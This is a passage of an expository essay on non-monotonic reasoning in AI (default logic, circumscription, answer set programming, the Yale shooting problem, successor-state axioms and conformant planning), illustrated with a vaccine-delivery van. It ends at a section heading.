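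McCarthy also discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. His suggestions and objections are consistent with the puzzle as stated, which doesn't entail that the boat works or that it is the only way across. People assume both, and McCarthy wanted programs to be able to do the same.

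### Failing to start and failing to arrive

Some conditions prevent an action and others spoil its effect. Nobody can row a boat away from the bank without oars, but a rower can set off in a boat with a slow leak and may sink halfway. Similarly, if the van has a flat battery, it stays at the depot, where the agent can find another van. If a bridge on the route is closed, the van can set out but has to stop at a barrier twenty minutes away.

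Under McCarthy's rule for moving toy blocks, if a program moves block x onto block y, then x will be on y unless something prevents it. The rule treats a block that is too heavy to lift the same way as one that slides off at the last moment. This is good enough for predicting success, but after a failure the program can't tell from the rule where the block is. An agent that has to recover from failures needs one rule about whether the van can set out and another about whether it will then arrive. The examples below concern only arrival.

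McCarthy's rule that "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it" becomes useful when the program adds the conjecture that nothing does. He admits that without this conjecture, the rule seems to mean only that a boat can cross unless it can't. Reiter and McCarthy proposed different ways of adding such a conjecture.

### Reiter's default rules

Raymond Reiter put the conjecture into the rules of inference. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. One of his rules has three parts, usually written like this:

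prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A default rule lets an agent infer the conclusion if it believes the prerequisite and the justification is consistent with its beliefs. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* gives the example of German football organisers, who expect a match to take place unless there is snow in the stadium. If they used an ordinary conditional, "if there is a match and no snow, it will take place", they would have to establish that there would be no snow before scheduling a match, so they could not schedule one in winter. The default rule requires only that they have no information that there will be snow.

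As before, let S be "the van sets out by the bridge route", A "the vaccine arrives by noon" and C "the bridge is closed". The agent has one default rule, S : A / A, and one strict rule, C → ¬A. Reiter called a set of beliefs that the agent can reach in this way an extension. Antoniou's method for computing one keeps two lists, the agent's current beliefs and the statements that must not turn up among them:

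1. The agent begins with S, C → ¬A and everything they entail.
2. S is among its beliefs and ¬A is not, so it can apply the default.
3. It adds A to its beliefs and puts ¬A on the forbidden list.
4. There are no more defaults to apply, and nothing on the forbidden list is among its beliefs, so those beliefs form an extension.

The agent then learns that the bridge is closed, adds C to its facts and starts again. The facts now entail ¬A, so the default fails its consistency check in step 2. The only extension now contains S, C and ¬A, and the agent predicts that the vaccine will be late.

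Before the news, the extension contains A and C → ¬A, which together entail ¬C, so the agent believes that the bridge is open merely because the van has set out for it. The designer can avoid this by dropping the strict rule and writing the default as S : ¬C / A. The agent then checks only that ¬C is consistent with its beliefs, and forms no belief about whether the bridge is open. If it learns of the closure, it stops predicting that the vaccine will arrive but doesn't predict that it will be late. In Pollock's terms, the closure undercuts this default, whereas with the strict rule it rebutted the conclusion.

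The default S : A / A doesn't mention closures, so the designer can add strict rules for ice and strikes later without changing it. But if a marathon takes over the road and the agent has no rule connecting marathons with late deliveries, the default still applies, even if the agent knows about the marathon. Default logic therefore lets the agent act without ruling out every exception, but it solves only part of the qualification problem because someone still has to specify what counts as an exception.

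### When defaults disagree

Suppose the map feed shows the bridge open but a driver reports that it is closed. If the agent has a default for trusting each source, applying either default blocks the other. There are two extensions. In one, the bridge is open and the vaccine arrives, and in the other, the bridge is closed and the vaccine is late. Antoniou's example is a Green who belongs to a motoring association. Greens typically dislike cars, and members of the association typically like them.

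A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is true in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about the bridge. A credulous reasoner accepts anything true in at least one extension, so it can support either answer. Reiter viewed default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. For the van, sceptical reasoning seems safest because the upstream crossing gets the vaccine there by noon in both extensions. Before half past ten, the agent can therefore recommend that crossing without deciding which source to believe. The designer could also rank the defaults, for instance by preferring a driver's report to the feed.

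Some sets of defaults have no extension. For example, a fleet might have a rule to send every van over the bridge if it is consistent to assume that there is no jam there. If sending every van causes a jam, applying the rule contradicts the assumption that allowed it. But if the rule isn't applied, the assumption is consistent, so the rule should apply. Reiter showed that this cannot happen with normal defaults, whose justification and conclusion are the same, as in S : A / A.

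Defaults can also express caution. McCarthy describes a traveller who wants to catch a train from a station across the tracks. If a train may be coming, he should use the footbridge. But he shouldn't conclude that a train *is* coming, because he would then think he was too late and give up. He needs a default that lets him infer "it is unsafe to cross the tracks" from "a train may be coming". An agent could use a similar default to recommend against the bridge whenever the deck might not bear the load. A default that assumes an action will succeed is a poor choice when failure would be disastrous.

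### Minimising abnormality

McCarthy preferred to keep the logic unchanged. His method, circumscription, adds the premise that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. The agent then uses ordinary deduction. The added premise is a kind of completeness premise, but the agent constructs it from the facts by a fixed recipe, so it changes when the facts change.

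If Σ(P) stands for the facts about a property P, the recipe produces every sentence of this form:

Σ(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

Here Φ is any property we might put in place of P. If Φ also fits the facts, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. In other words, P applies to no more things than the facts require. Suppose P is "is an obstacle", and the facts are just that the roadworks and the ice are obstacles. If we take Φ to be "is the roadworks or the ice", we can deduce that there are no other obstacles. If we add that a strike is an obstacle, this Φ no longer fits the facts and the deduction fails.

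For the bridge, let Ab mean that something is abnormal about the journey. The agent has two rules:

- S ∧ ¬Ab → A (if the van sets out and nothing is abnormal, the vaccine arrives by noon).
- C → Ab (a closed bridge is abnormal).

Once the van has set out, five situations fit these rules.

| Bridge | Abnormal? | Vaccine there by noon? | Minimal before the news? | Minimal after news of the closure? |
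|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | no | yes | yes | ruled out |
| open | yes | yes | no | ruled out |
| open | yes | no | no | ruled out |
| closed | yes | yes | no | yes |
| closed | yes | no | no | yes |

A situation is minimal if no other situation that fits the facts is less abnormal. Before the news, only the top row is minimal, so the agent concludes that the vaccine will arrive. After the news, the two bottom rows are equally abnormal, so the agent draws no conclusion about the vaccine. To predict that the vaccine will be late, it also needs C → ¬A.

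The table allows everything except the known facts to vary when we compare situations. McCarthy's original definition compared only situations that differed solely in the property being minimised. Under that definition, the row with an open bridge and a late vaccine would also be minimal, because removing the abnormality while keeping the vaccine late would break the first rule. McCarthy avoided this in his blocks example by minimising obstacles using only the facts about obstacles, and applying the rule about success afterwards. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) presents a more general version, which McCarthy mostly uses to minimise the abnormality of different *aspects* of things. The van can then have an abnormal arrival time but still be normal in having a working radio. With only one kind of abnormality, news of the closure would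 also stop the agent from assuming that it could call the driver.

McCarthy acknowledges that this makes the results depend on which vocabulary the designer chooses. He also accepts that his method commits him to the existence of things like "something wrong with the boat". He challenges anyone who wants to avoid this to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their favourite formalism.

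McCarthy doubts that probabilities would make circumscription unnecessary, because people think of the normal reading of the puzzle, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider those possibilities, let alone their probabilities. But he thinks somebody who met six real people with this problem on a riverbank should treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis. A program might act on it at once or look for further facts first.

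### Exceptions in answer set programming

Answer set programming is a way of writing such rules so that a computer can solve them. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement that follows. This is negation as failure. The bridge rules, with an exception for vans that have an emergency permit, look like this:

```
arrives :- sets_out, not ab.
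ab :- closed, not let_through.
let_through :- permit.
```

The default rule is that the vaccine arrives if the van sets out and the program can't derive that anything is abnormal. A closed bridge counts as abnormal unless the van can get through. A permit lets it through, so the permit is an exception to an exception.

| Facts | What the program derives | Does it predict arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| The van sets out | `arrives` | yes |
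| The van sets out, the bridge is closed | `ab` | no |
| The van sets out, the bridge is closed, the van has a permit | `let_through`, `arrives` | yes |

To check an answer, we can guess a complete set of true statements, delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, and drop the "not" conditions from the other rules. If the remaining rules produce exactly the set we guessed, that set is a stable model. With the closure and the permit, the guess contains `let_through`, so we delete the rule for `ab`. The remaining rules then derive `arrives`, and the guess is a stable model.

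*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern for the textbook example of birds and penguins. It also describes a family of algorithms that learn such exceptions from data. Such an algorithm starts with the rule that birds fly and adds the abnormality condition when the data include a penguin that doesn't. A delivery agent could learn about marathons this way, but probably only after a marathon had delayed a van.

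Answer set programs also distinguish between "not closed", which means that the program cannot prove the bridge is closed, and "-closed", which means that it has established that the bridge is open. The designer can therefore let the agent presume that there is no ice but require evidence that the deck will bear the load. This seems to me better than using the same standard for every exception, though the designer has to know which exceptions are dangerous.

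The most familiar solver, clingo, replaces each variable in a program with every object it could stand for, then searches for stable models. Tudor and colleagues argue that this prevents it from scaling to large bodies of knowledge. They prefer s(CASP), which some of them helped to develop. It starts from a question, works backwards through the relevant rules and returns its derivation as an explanation. Researchers have used it to plan household tasks in a simulated home and to find gaps in the requirements for avionics systems. For the van, the explanation would show that the prediction depended on finding no abnormality.

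Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) use clingo for a different kind of default reasoning in *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*. They encode rational closure, which ranks rules by how exceptional their conditions are. Suppose that vans on the bridge route normally arrive on time, but vans held at the barrier, all of which are on that route, normally arrive late. The method ranks the barrier rule higher because a van held there would break the more general rule. For a van at the barrier, the method discards the lowest rank, which contains the general rule, and concludes that the van will be late without needing an abnormality condition in the general rule.

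However, the method discards whole ranks of rules. If another low-ranking rule is that vans on the bridge route normally have a working radio, that rule is discarded too, and the agent can't infer that it could call the driver. Dennison and colleagues report that their encoding runs faster than the existing solver InfOCF, but the encoding accepts only questions whose condition and conclusion are single statements or their negations.

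### The Yale shooting problem

By the mid-1980s, many researchers assumed that default logics would solve the frame problem, which is how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this assumption in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. They asked whether it follows in these logics that the victim is dead.

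Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, wrote four axioms:

1. The victim is alive in the starting situation, s₀.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots, the victim is dead afterwards, and the fact that he was alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event is still true after it.

In symbols, the last axiom is this:

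T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s)).

T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, RESULT(e, s) is the situation after event e, and AB(f, e, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to e in s. Minimising AB should make facts persist unless something changes them. No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the gun should stay loaded and the victim should die, but there are two minimal models.

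| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | victim alive, gun loaded | victim alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | victim alive, gun loaded | victim alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | victim dead | victim alive |
| The only abnormality | the victim's being alive, when somebody shoots | the gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because the shot is abnormal for the victim if the gun stays loaded, and the wait is abnormal for the gun if it doesn't. Both models in the table have exactly one, and the two abnormalities are different, so minimisation does not favour the victim's death over the gun's mysterious unloading.

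Someone who assumes normality from the beginning of the story onwards reaches the intended model, in which the victim survives the loading, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills him. Someone who starts at the end instead assumes that the shot is not abnormal for the victim, meaning that he survives it. The gun must then have become unloaded during the wait, which gives the other model.

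The same problem occurs in other non-monotonic logics. Hanks and McDermott replaced circumscription with Reiter's defaults, which assume that each fact is normal whenever that is consistent, and found two extensions that matched the two models. McDermott's own non-monotonic logic gave the same result. Hanks and McDermott were surprised because two extensions usually come from rules that obviously conflict, like those about Greens and motorists. This example has only one default rule, but applying it to the gun prevents us from applying it to the victim.

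A sceptical reasoner can conclude only that the victim is alive or dead. A reasoner that follows Reiter's suggestion and selects one extension may select the wrong one and predict that the victim will survive, even though the axioms are all true of the story and include no rule that waiting unloads guns. Checking the agent's facts would not find this error, because it comes from treating two patterns of change as equally normal when people would consider only one of them plausible.

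The same thing can happen to the vaccine. Suppose the agent loads the vaccine, drives to the clinic and unloads it. By default, the vaccine stays in the van, and the clinic's empty refrigerator stays empty. In the intended model, unloading changes the refrigerator. In the unintended one, the vaccine disappears from the van during the drive, so unloading leaves the refrigerator empty. Both models have one abnormality, so a sceptical agent could fail to recommend a good plan, while a credulous one could find support for predicting that it will fail.

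### Repairs that use time or causes

In the intended model, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the abnormality occurs later, at the shot. To select this model, Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the models in which abnormality occurs as late as possible, and developed a logic that minimises what is known about each situation, starting with the earliest. Vladimir Lifschitz got the same result by modifying circumscription so that it could minimise abnormality at one point at a time and give priority to earlier points.

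Hanks and McDermott thought such repairs gave up much of the original promise of circumscription, which was supposed to work for any problem without special instructions. If researchers first have to decide which conclusions are sensible and then design a minimisation rule to produce them, the conclusions depend mainly on the researchers' judgement. They also noted that delaying abnormality isn't always right. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. It would also be reasonable to assume that a vaccine had spoiled after a day in a warm van.

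Preferring late changes also gives bad explanations. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, discuss a "murder mystery" in which we don't know whether the gun was loaded. Somebody shoots at Fred and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. The obvious conclusion is that the gun was loaded. But preferring abnormalities to happen as late as possible implies that Fred survived the shot and died for no reason during the wait.

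Other researchers required changes to have causes. The axioms then specify which events cause which changes, and the reasoner minimises causes instead of abnormalities. Waiting does not cause a gun to become unloaded, so the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In the murder mystery, only a shot from a loaded gun could have caused the death, so the gun was loaded. This seems to me closer to how people think about both stories. But it still assumes that the list of causes is complete. If a thief took the vaccine from the van and the agent had no rule about theft, the agent could not explain the empty van.

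### The cost of checking for exceptions

To apply a default, the agent has to check that the default's justification is consistent with everything else it believes, which can take a long time. Georg Gottlob determined the complexity of this problem in 1992 for propositional default logic, in which rules contain no variables.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
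| Is the conclusion in at least one extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is the conclusion in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

These classes are one level above NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. For defaults, a proposed solution is a set of rules to apply, and even checking it may require a hard search, because the agent has to establish what the rules and facts entail and what is consistent with them. *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* shows that the two questions about conclusions are just as hard when every default is normal, even though normal defaults guarantee that an extension exists. With full first-order logic, no program can answer these questions in every case.

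An agent that checked a million combinations a second would need about eighteen minutes to try every combination of thirty defaults, which would leave it some time before half past ten. With forty defaults, it would need almost thirteen days. Real solvers are much more efficient, and Gottlob's results concern the hardest cases, not typical ones. But if the agent has to act soon, its designer should not assume that an answer will always arrive in time.

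One remedy is to write the rules in layers. In the bridge program, the agent can settle whether the van has a permit, then whether anything is abnormal, and then whether the vaccine will arrive. No rule depends on its own negation, even indirectly, so there is exactly one stable model and the agent can find it quickly. However, the designer then can't write two rules that each apply only if the other doesn't, and the conflict between the feed and the driver has that form.

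Another option is to stop the search early, but this is riskier for default reasoning than for deduction. Because deduction is monotonic, an agent that finds a proof halfway through its files can stop. An agent that applies a default at that point has checked only half of its files for exceptions, and the report of the closure may be in the other half. A deductive agent loses this advantage if its proof uses a completeness premise, because it would have to search the same files to justify that premise. Either agent should check the latest road reports first and tell the dispatcher which files it had no time to search.

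## Action descriptions that use ordinary deduction

An agent that relies on default rules has to look for exceptions each time it applies a rule, often with a deadline approaching. The designer can do this work beforehand by deciding which conditions matter to each action and writing axioms that assume no others do. The agent then only has to deduce what follows from the axioms.

### Lists of preconditions and effects

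STRIPS, a problem solver from the Stanford Research Institute, was an early step in this direction. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe how it searches for a sequence of operators that turns a model of the initial situation into one in which it can prove the goal. An operator is an action with its preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. The operator for the bridge might look like this:

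| | Drive by the bridge route |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | van at the depot, bridge open |
| Delete | van at the depot |
| Add | van at the clinic |

The program works out the result of an action by making the listed changes and leaving every other fact as it was. Neither list mentions the vaccine, so if it was in the van at the depot, it is still in the van at the clinic.

This saves the designer a lot of writing. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recalls how McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone could start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. Their first axioms allowed for the possibility that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear. They had to add axioms stating what the action leaves unchanged, and *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require as many as *mn* of these.

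A STRIPS effect rule is not a classical conditional, although it looks like one. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) shows why with the shooting story. The rule for shooting is that if the gun is loaded, the victim is not alive afterwards. If this were a classical conditional, we could take its contrapositive and conclude that shooting at a living person unloads the gun. That step makes no sense because the rule's condition describes the state before the action and its effect describes the state after.

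The lists also rely on the unstated assumptions that an action always works if its preconditions hold, that it has no effects beyond those listed, and that nobody else changes anything in the meantime.

### Precondition and successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned these assumptions into axioms of ordinary logic. He used the situation calculus, in which S₀ is the starting situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to another. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) gives the general form of his two kinds of axiom, which comes to this if we leave out the objects involved:

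Poss(A, s) ↔ Π(s)

F(do(a, s)) ↔ Φ(a, s)

The precondition axiom specifies exactly when action A is possible. The successor-state axiom specifies exactly when fluent F holds after an action. Its right-hand side normally states that either the action made F true, or F was already true and the action did not make it false.

In the van's case, let "cross" be the whole drive from the depot to the clinic by the bridge, and "return" the drive back. The two axioms for crossing are:

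Poss(cross, s) ↔ AtDepot(s) ∧ Open(s)

AtClinic(do(a, s)) ↔ a = cross ∨ (AtClinic(s) ∧ a ≠ return)

The van can cross if and only if it is at the depot and the bridge is open. It is at the clinic after an action if and only if the action was crossing, or it was there already and did not return. The plan also needs these axioms:

- InVan(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (InVan(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
- Delivered(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unload ∨ Delivered(s)
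- AtDepot(do(a, s)) ↔ a = return ∨ (AtDepot(s) ∧ a ≠ cross)
- Open(do(a, s)) ↔ Open(s)

The last one means that no action in the model opens or closes the bridge.

Each fluent has one successor-state axiom, however many actions there are. In the Yale shooting problem, a similar axiom listing every action that unloads the gun would rule out the model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

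Brachman and Levesque (2005) derive these axioms from ordinary effect axioms, such as "if the van crosses, it is at the clinic". For each fluent, they collect all the conditions under which an action makes it true and all those under which an action makes it false, and assume that there are no others. Given that assumption, rewriting the effect axioms as an "if and only if" is mechanical.

### Working back from the goal

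Regression replaces a statement about a later situation with an equivalent one about an earlier situation, by substituting the right-hand side of the successor-state axiom. Suppose the agent wants Delivered to be true. It is false at ten o'clock, and only unloading makes it true, so the agent takes unloading as the last action. It then works backwards:

| Action | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
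| unload | AtClinic, InVan |
| cross | AtDepot, Open, InVan |
| load | AtDepot, Open, vaccine at the depot |

The middle row takes the most work. Before unloading, the van must be at the clinic with the vaccine inside. If the previous action is crossing, the axiom for AtClinic makes the first of these conditions true at once. For the vaccine, the axiom gives:

InVan(do(cross, s)) ↔ cross = load ∨ (InVan(s) ∧ cross ≠ unload)

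Another axiom states that actions with different names are different, so crossing is neither loading nor unloading. The right-hand side therefore reduces to InVan(s), so the vaccine is in the van after crossing if and only if it was there before. Crossing also has the preconditions AtDepot and Open. Loading makes InVan true, and its preconditions are that the van and the vaccine are both at the depot.

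The bottom row describes conditions at ten o'clock, so the agent can compare them with what it knows. If all three conditions hold, the plan is to load, cross and unload. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) describes regression as sound and complete, meaning that regression gives the same answers as deduction from the axioms. A theorem prover can also find the plan directly by proving that some reachable situation satisfies the goal, as the lecture notes *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* explain. The proof produces the term do(unload, do(cross, do(load, S₀))) for that situation, and reading the term from the inside out gives the plan.

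Nothing in this derivation is defeasible. If the agent learns that it is raining, the proof is still a proof.

### Where the exceptions went

The axioms don't mention flat batteries, but they imply that a flat battery can't stop the van from setting out. Read from right to left, the precondition axiom means that a van at the depot can cross whenever the bridge is open, regardless of anything else. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) similarly points out that a broken motor can't make a robot's action impossible if the axiom doesn't mention motors. The successor-state axiom for AtClinic implies that a van that crosses always arrives, regardless of ice. The one for InVan rules out theft, because stealing is not one of the actions.

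The "if and only if" is therefore a completeness premise, and the designer has asserted one for every action and every fluent. Unlike an agent with a default rule, an agent with Reiter's axioms doesn't look for exceptions when deciding what to do, because the designer looked for them when writing the axioms, perhaps years earlier.

Reiter's recipe for producing the axioms is itself non-monotonic. Suppose the designer adds a ferry that also takes the van to the clinic and applies the recipe again. The old axiom implied that a van that took the ferry from the depot would not be at the clinic afterwards. The new axiom has "a = ferry" on its right-hand side, so that conclusion no longer follows, although the designer withdrew none of the original effect axioms. However, the designer applies the recipe, and the agent uses only the resulting axioms.

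Reiter calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues do not think any notation could remove the qualification problem, because it arises as soon as someone decides what to include in a model. In their example, flipping a switch turns on the light only if a war has not destroyed the power line. They are surely right that every description leaves something out, but the choice of notation still affects how hard it is to add the missing condition later.

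*And nothing else*, by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, discusses specifications of computer procedures, which become long and hard to change because there is no convenient way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else". The paper adapts the same kind of axiom to solve this. A programmer who can read all the code has much better grounds for claiming that a description is complete than somebody describing a road.

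### Listing the causes of a change

In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed keeping the effect axioms and adding a list of the actions that could explain each kind of change. In Schubert's version of his example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down or dropped it. So a robot that was holding an object and has only walked since then is still holding it. Schubert calls these explanation closure axioms. They are usually much shorter than a full set of frame axioms, because only a few actions change any given fact and each action leaves most facts unchanged.

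Explanation closure requires the designer to know less than Reiter's scheme does. A robot that walks up to a window will be next to that window, but it may also end up next to the neighbouring one, depending on where it stops. It would therefore be false to say that the robot comes to be next to an object if and only if it goes to that object, and the designer may not know the true condition. With explanation closure, the designer can say that the robot comes to be next to an object *only if* it goes to something nearby. This implies that the robot is not next to the distant door, but leaves open whether it is next to the neighbouring window. Schubert thinks the question should stay open, since assuming by default that the robot is not next to that window could be dangerous if the blinds were up and there were a sniper across the street.

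The drawback is that somebody has to write the closure axioms by hand. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) notes that Reiter's method can generate its axioms automatically for a restricted class of problems, and that both methods are limited to deterministic actions, which always have the same result in a given situation.

Schubert also used closure axioms to defend STRIPS, which leaves a fact unchanged unless the action's description lists it as changed. He proved that, for facts about what his robot is holding, this rule gives exactly the conclusions that follow deductively from the axioms, even though it looks like a default rule. Each answer needs only a quick look-up. For harder cases, he proposed a procedure that marks a fact as questionable when the program cannot prove whether the latest action changed it. So a planner can use the STRIPS rule without default reasoning, provided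 the closure axioms are true.

In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (1994), Schubert tried the method on about a dozen problems that Erik Sandewall had collected as a challenge for non-monotonic logics, including a version of the Yale shooting problem. Monotonic reasoning was enough for all but one, a variant of McCarthy's puzzle about a potato in a car's tailpipe, for which he suggested using probabilities.

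Schubert's solutions need an extra premise about which relevant actions took place. One might object that a good logic should supply this premise by default. Schubert replies by adding a sentence to the shooting story, saying that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the firing. Readers then stop assuming that the gun is still loaded, even though the sentence is a tautology. He thinks no reasonable logic would let a tautology remove a conclusion, so the premise must have been part of how readers understood the story. This is a good argument for stating the premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

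Schubert replies that planners can often make the assumption of no interference true. Someone who intends to repaint a room doesn't intend to let other people interfere, and can lock the door. The delivery agent can promise that its own driver won't unload the vaccine halfway, but it can't promise anything about the river. Schubert had already conceded in 1990 that his axioms were plainly false of the world at large. One of them implies that nothing anywhere moves while the robot picks up a box. He also mentioned that a traffic jam or a strike can defeat a plan to wait for a bus, and he thought probabilities were the most promising way to deal with such cases.

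### Plans for more than one possible state

An agent that doesn't know whether the bridge is open can still use deduction by considering several states at once. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues represent what an agent believes as a set of possible states. After an action, the new set contains every state that the action could produce from a state in the old set. An observation removes the states that don't fit it.

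A conformant plan achieves the goal from every state in the set without any observations. Suppose the agent doesn't know about the bridge but is sure that the upstream road is clear.

| State | Bridge | Upstream road | Does the agent consider it possible? | Bridge route works? | Upstream route works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | clear | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | closed | clear | yes | no | yes |
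| 3 | open | blocked | no | yes | no |
| 4 | closed | blocked | no | no | no |

The upstream route works in states 1 and 2, so it is a conformant plan. If the bridge authority then reports that the bridge is closed, only state 2 remains and the plan still works. If it reports that the bridge is open, only state 1 remains and the plan still works, although the bridge would now be quicker. A plan that succeeds in every state in a set also succeeds in every state in any subset, and deduction is monotonic for the same reason.

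But suppose there has been a landslide and the real state is 4. The bridge authority truthfully reports that the bridge is closed, which leaves the agent with only state 2. The agent has no reason to doubt its plan, but the van will not get through. If somebody then reports the landslide, no states are left. Any plan works in every member of an empty set, so the test for conformant plans becomes useless. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues require belief states to contain at least one state, and an agent whose set is empty has to reconsider what it thought was possible.

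A contingent plan includes observations, and the agent's later actions depend on the results. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of the two roads is usable but not which one, so it considers states 2 and 3 possible. Neither route works in both states, and a van that tries the bridge first and turns back arrives too late, at 12:10. But if the agent phones the bridge authority and then chooses the route, the vaccine arrives on time in either state. The plan has to cover every answer the authority might give, and it relies on that answer being right. Kelly and Pearce (2015) credit Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque with adding knowledge-producing actions like this call to Reiter's scheme in a way that still allows regression.

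The designer can also allow an action to have more than one possible result. Crossing might take the van either to the clinic or to a barrier. Regression then has to find the states from which an action is *certain* to achieve the goal. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues distinguish this from finding the states from which it *might* achieve the goal, which is useful for working out what happened but not for planning.

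A designer can make the agent safer by adding more possible states and results, but has to leave some out for the agent to recommend anything. Vans can break down on any road, so an agent that took account of every possible breakdown would never find a conformant plan. A plan is therefore conformant only relative to the possibilities the designer included.

### When an axiom turns out to be false

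One morning the van is at the depot, the bridge is open, and the van won't start because its battery is flat. The obvious repair is to add an axiom:

Flat(s) → ¬Poss(cross, s)

This doesn't work because the old precondition axiom still implies that a van at the depot can cross whenever the bridge is open. Together, the two axioms entail that a van at the depot never has a flat battery while the bridge is open. The agent's records show that one did this morning, so its beliefs are now contradictory.

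*On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) gives the simplest version of this problem. One law is that an action is impossible when *p* is true, and another is that the same action is possible when *p* is true. The laws are consistent, but only because they imply that *p* is never true. An agent with laws like these might run for months before it encountered a situation where *p* was true, and its designer might not notice the problem until then.

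In the answer set program, the designer could have added the line `ab :- flat.` and left the rest alone, because the default rule already allowed for abnormality. Here the old axiom entails that the van can cross, and monotonicity guarantees that no additional axiom will remove that conclusion. The designer has to take the old axiom out and put in a replacement:

Poss(cross, s) ↔ AtDepot(s) ∧ Open(s) ∧ ¬Flat(s)

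The designer also needs a successor-state axiom for Flat, and regression will now add "the battery is not flat" to the conditions the agent checks at ten o'clock.

Varzinczak's paper is about how to give up such laws systematically. In his example, an agent believes that it can buy coffee from a machine whenever it has a token, but then a blackout prevents it from doing so. He keeps this law separate from the law that the agent *cannot* buy coffee without a token, whereas Reiter's precondition axiom combines the two. The separation is useful because the blackout refutes only the first law. Similarly, the flat battery leaves it true that the van can't cross a closed bridge.

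In Varzinczak's method, a model is a set of possible states with arrows that show where each action can lead. The agent has a set of such models and believes a law if it holds in all of them. Throwing models away cannot get rid of a law, because it still holds in the ones that are left. The agent has to *add* a model in which the law fails:

1. To give up the law that it can buy coffee when it has a token, the agent copies one of its models and deletes the buying arrows from a state in which it has a token.
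2. To give up the law that buying with a token produces a hot drink, it adds an arrow from a state with a token to a state without a hot drink.

In both cases the new model should differ from the old one as little as possible. For instance, when the machine runs out of cups, the agent gets no hot drink, and so no coffee, because coffee is always hot in this example. But the agent should still believe that buying uses up the token.

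The original model stays in the set, so the agent stops believing the law without coming to believe the opposite. There can be more than one smallest change. The blackout case has three, because the agent might have a token while holding coffee, some other hot drink or nothing hot, and each change prevents buying in only one of these states. A real blackout would prevent it in all of them. The method removes a false law without causing other damage, but somebody still has to discover the blackout and write a better law.

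It may not even be clear that a law is wrong. Schubert gives the example of painting a wall blue and later finding it another colour. He should revise his axiom about painting if blue paint turns green as it dries, but his record of what happened if a prankster came out of the closet and painted the wall red. The agent has the same choice if the van reaches the clinic without the vaccine. Deduction shows only that the agent's axioms and its record can't all be true.

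A designer can also weaken laws instead of replacing them. *Action Theory Evolution* (2008) describes a system by Li and Pereira that can make a law about an action's effects defeasible. If the designer does this to the law about crossing, the agent has a default rule again.

Varzinczak expects the laws about when actions are possible to be wrong at first, and regards correcting them as a way of approaching the qualification problem. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. The fleet loses one morning to a flat battery, and the corrected axiom prevents the same mistake in every later delivery. It is a bad way to find out how much weight the bridge can carry, because the first mistake could make the bridge collapse.

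## Planners that assume no obstacle until one is found

A designer who writes complete axioms for every action has to know beforehand everything the actions can do. An agent that is still learning about the world can't know this. It may discover at any time that one of its actions has an effect it had not considered, which may spoil a plan it has already made. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues that such an agent has to plan defeasibly. It should adopt a plan on the assumption that no step interferes with another, and revise the plan if it finds that one does.

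### A search that may never end

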